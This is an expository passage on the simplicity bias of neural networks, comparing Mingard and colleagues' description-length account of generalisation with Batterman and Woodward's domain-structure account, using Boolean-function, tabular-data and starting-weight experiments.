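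They studied functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity in bits.

The number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K, which cancels the 2^(−K) fall in the probability of each one, so a random network is about as likely to produce a function of one complexity as of another. A learner with a slightly weaker bias would mostly produce complicated functions. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), functions with K = 100 would together be 2⁸, or 256, times as likely as functions with K = 20.

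Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias towards simple functions by increasing the starting weights, which makes random functions more complicated in networks with the tanh activation function. They trained on 64 of the strings and tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than guessing. The network with small starting weights generalised well when the correct function was simple. The network with large starting weights did significantly worse, even though it still favoured the simplest functions by a factor of about 10²⁵ over the average function. Both failed when the correct function was very complicated. Fully connected networks trained on small sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images also got worse as the starting weights grew.

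The two accounts conflict less than their wording suggests. Mingard and colleagues accept the no-free-lunch theorems, by which all learners do equally badly when averaged over every possible target, so they too need the data to have the right structure. Batterman and Woodward think this structure is a set of features specific to images, while Mingard and colleagues require only that the correct labels have a short description. They suggest that networks succeed across many sciences because this is generally true of nature.

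The bit-string results support Mingard and colleagues' view that the inputs need not be smooth. All 128 strings occur equally often, so the bits are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The inputs therefore have neither image smoothness nor a steep spectrum, yet the network still generalises when the rule is simple. However, the system is tiny, and the training set contains half of all possible inputs.

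Results on tabular data support Batterman and Woodward's view that description length is not the right ordering. "Yes if age is above 40" is about as short as a rule can be, but it is a step, and ordinary networks do badly on steps. Teney and colleagues tested networks on lists of numbers labelled by where their sum falls in a repeating cycle. Shortening the cycle does not make the rule longer, yet ordinary networks stopped generalising when the cycle was short. Ordinary networks seem to prefer functions that are both simple and slowly varying.

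The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Changing the programming language changes the length of every shortest description by at most a fixed amount, which stops mattering with unlimited data but can be decisive with a few thousand rows. In Grinsztajn and colleagues' rotated tables, a rule about one column becomes a rule about a mixture of columns. Specifying a rotation of ten columns takes 45 angles, or 450 bits at ten bits each. A language built on single columns makes the original rule short and the rotated one long, and it is the better language for real tables. Choosing it uses a fact about the domain, which is Batterman and Woodward's point.

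An experiment could distinguish the views more clearly by varying the strength of the bias within one family of networks, as changing the starting weights does for tanh networks. It would train these networks on photographs and on tables, with the same number of examples and with labels that compress about equally well, to find which strength generalises best on each. If the same strength is best for both, a general preference for simple functions explains the generalisation, and the smoothness of photographs is incidental. If tables do best with a weaker preference for slow functions even when their rules are just as short, then the functions a network should prefer depend on the domain. The smoothing experiment of 2022 points towards the second outcome, but it changed the labels and not the strength of the bias.
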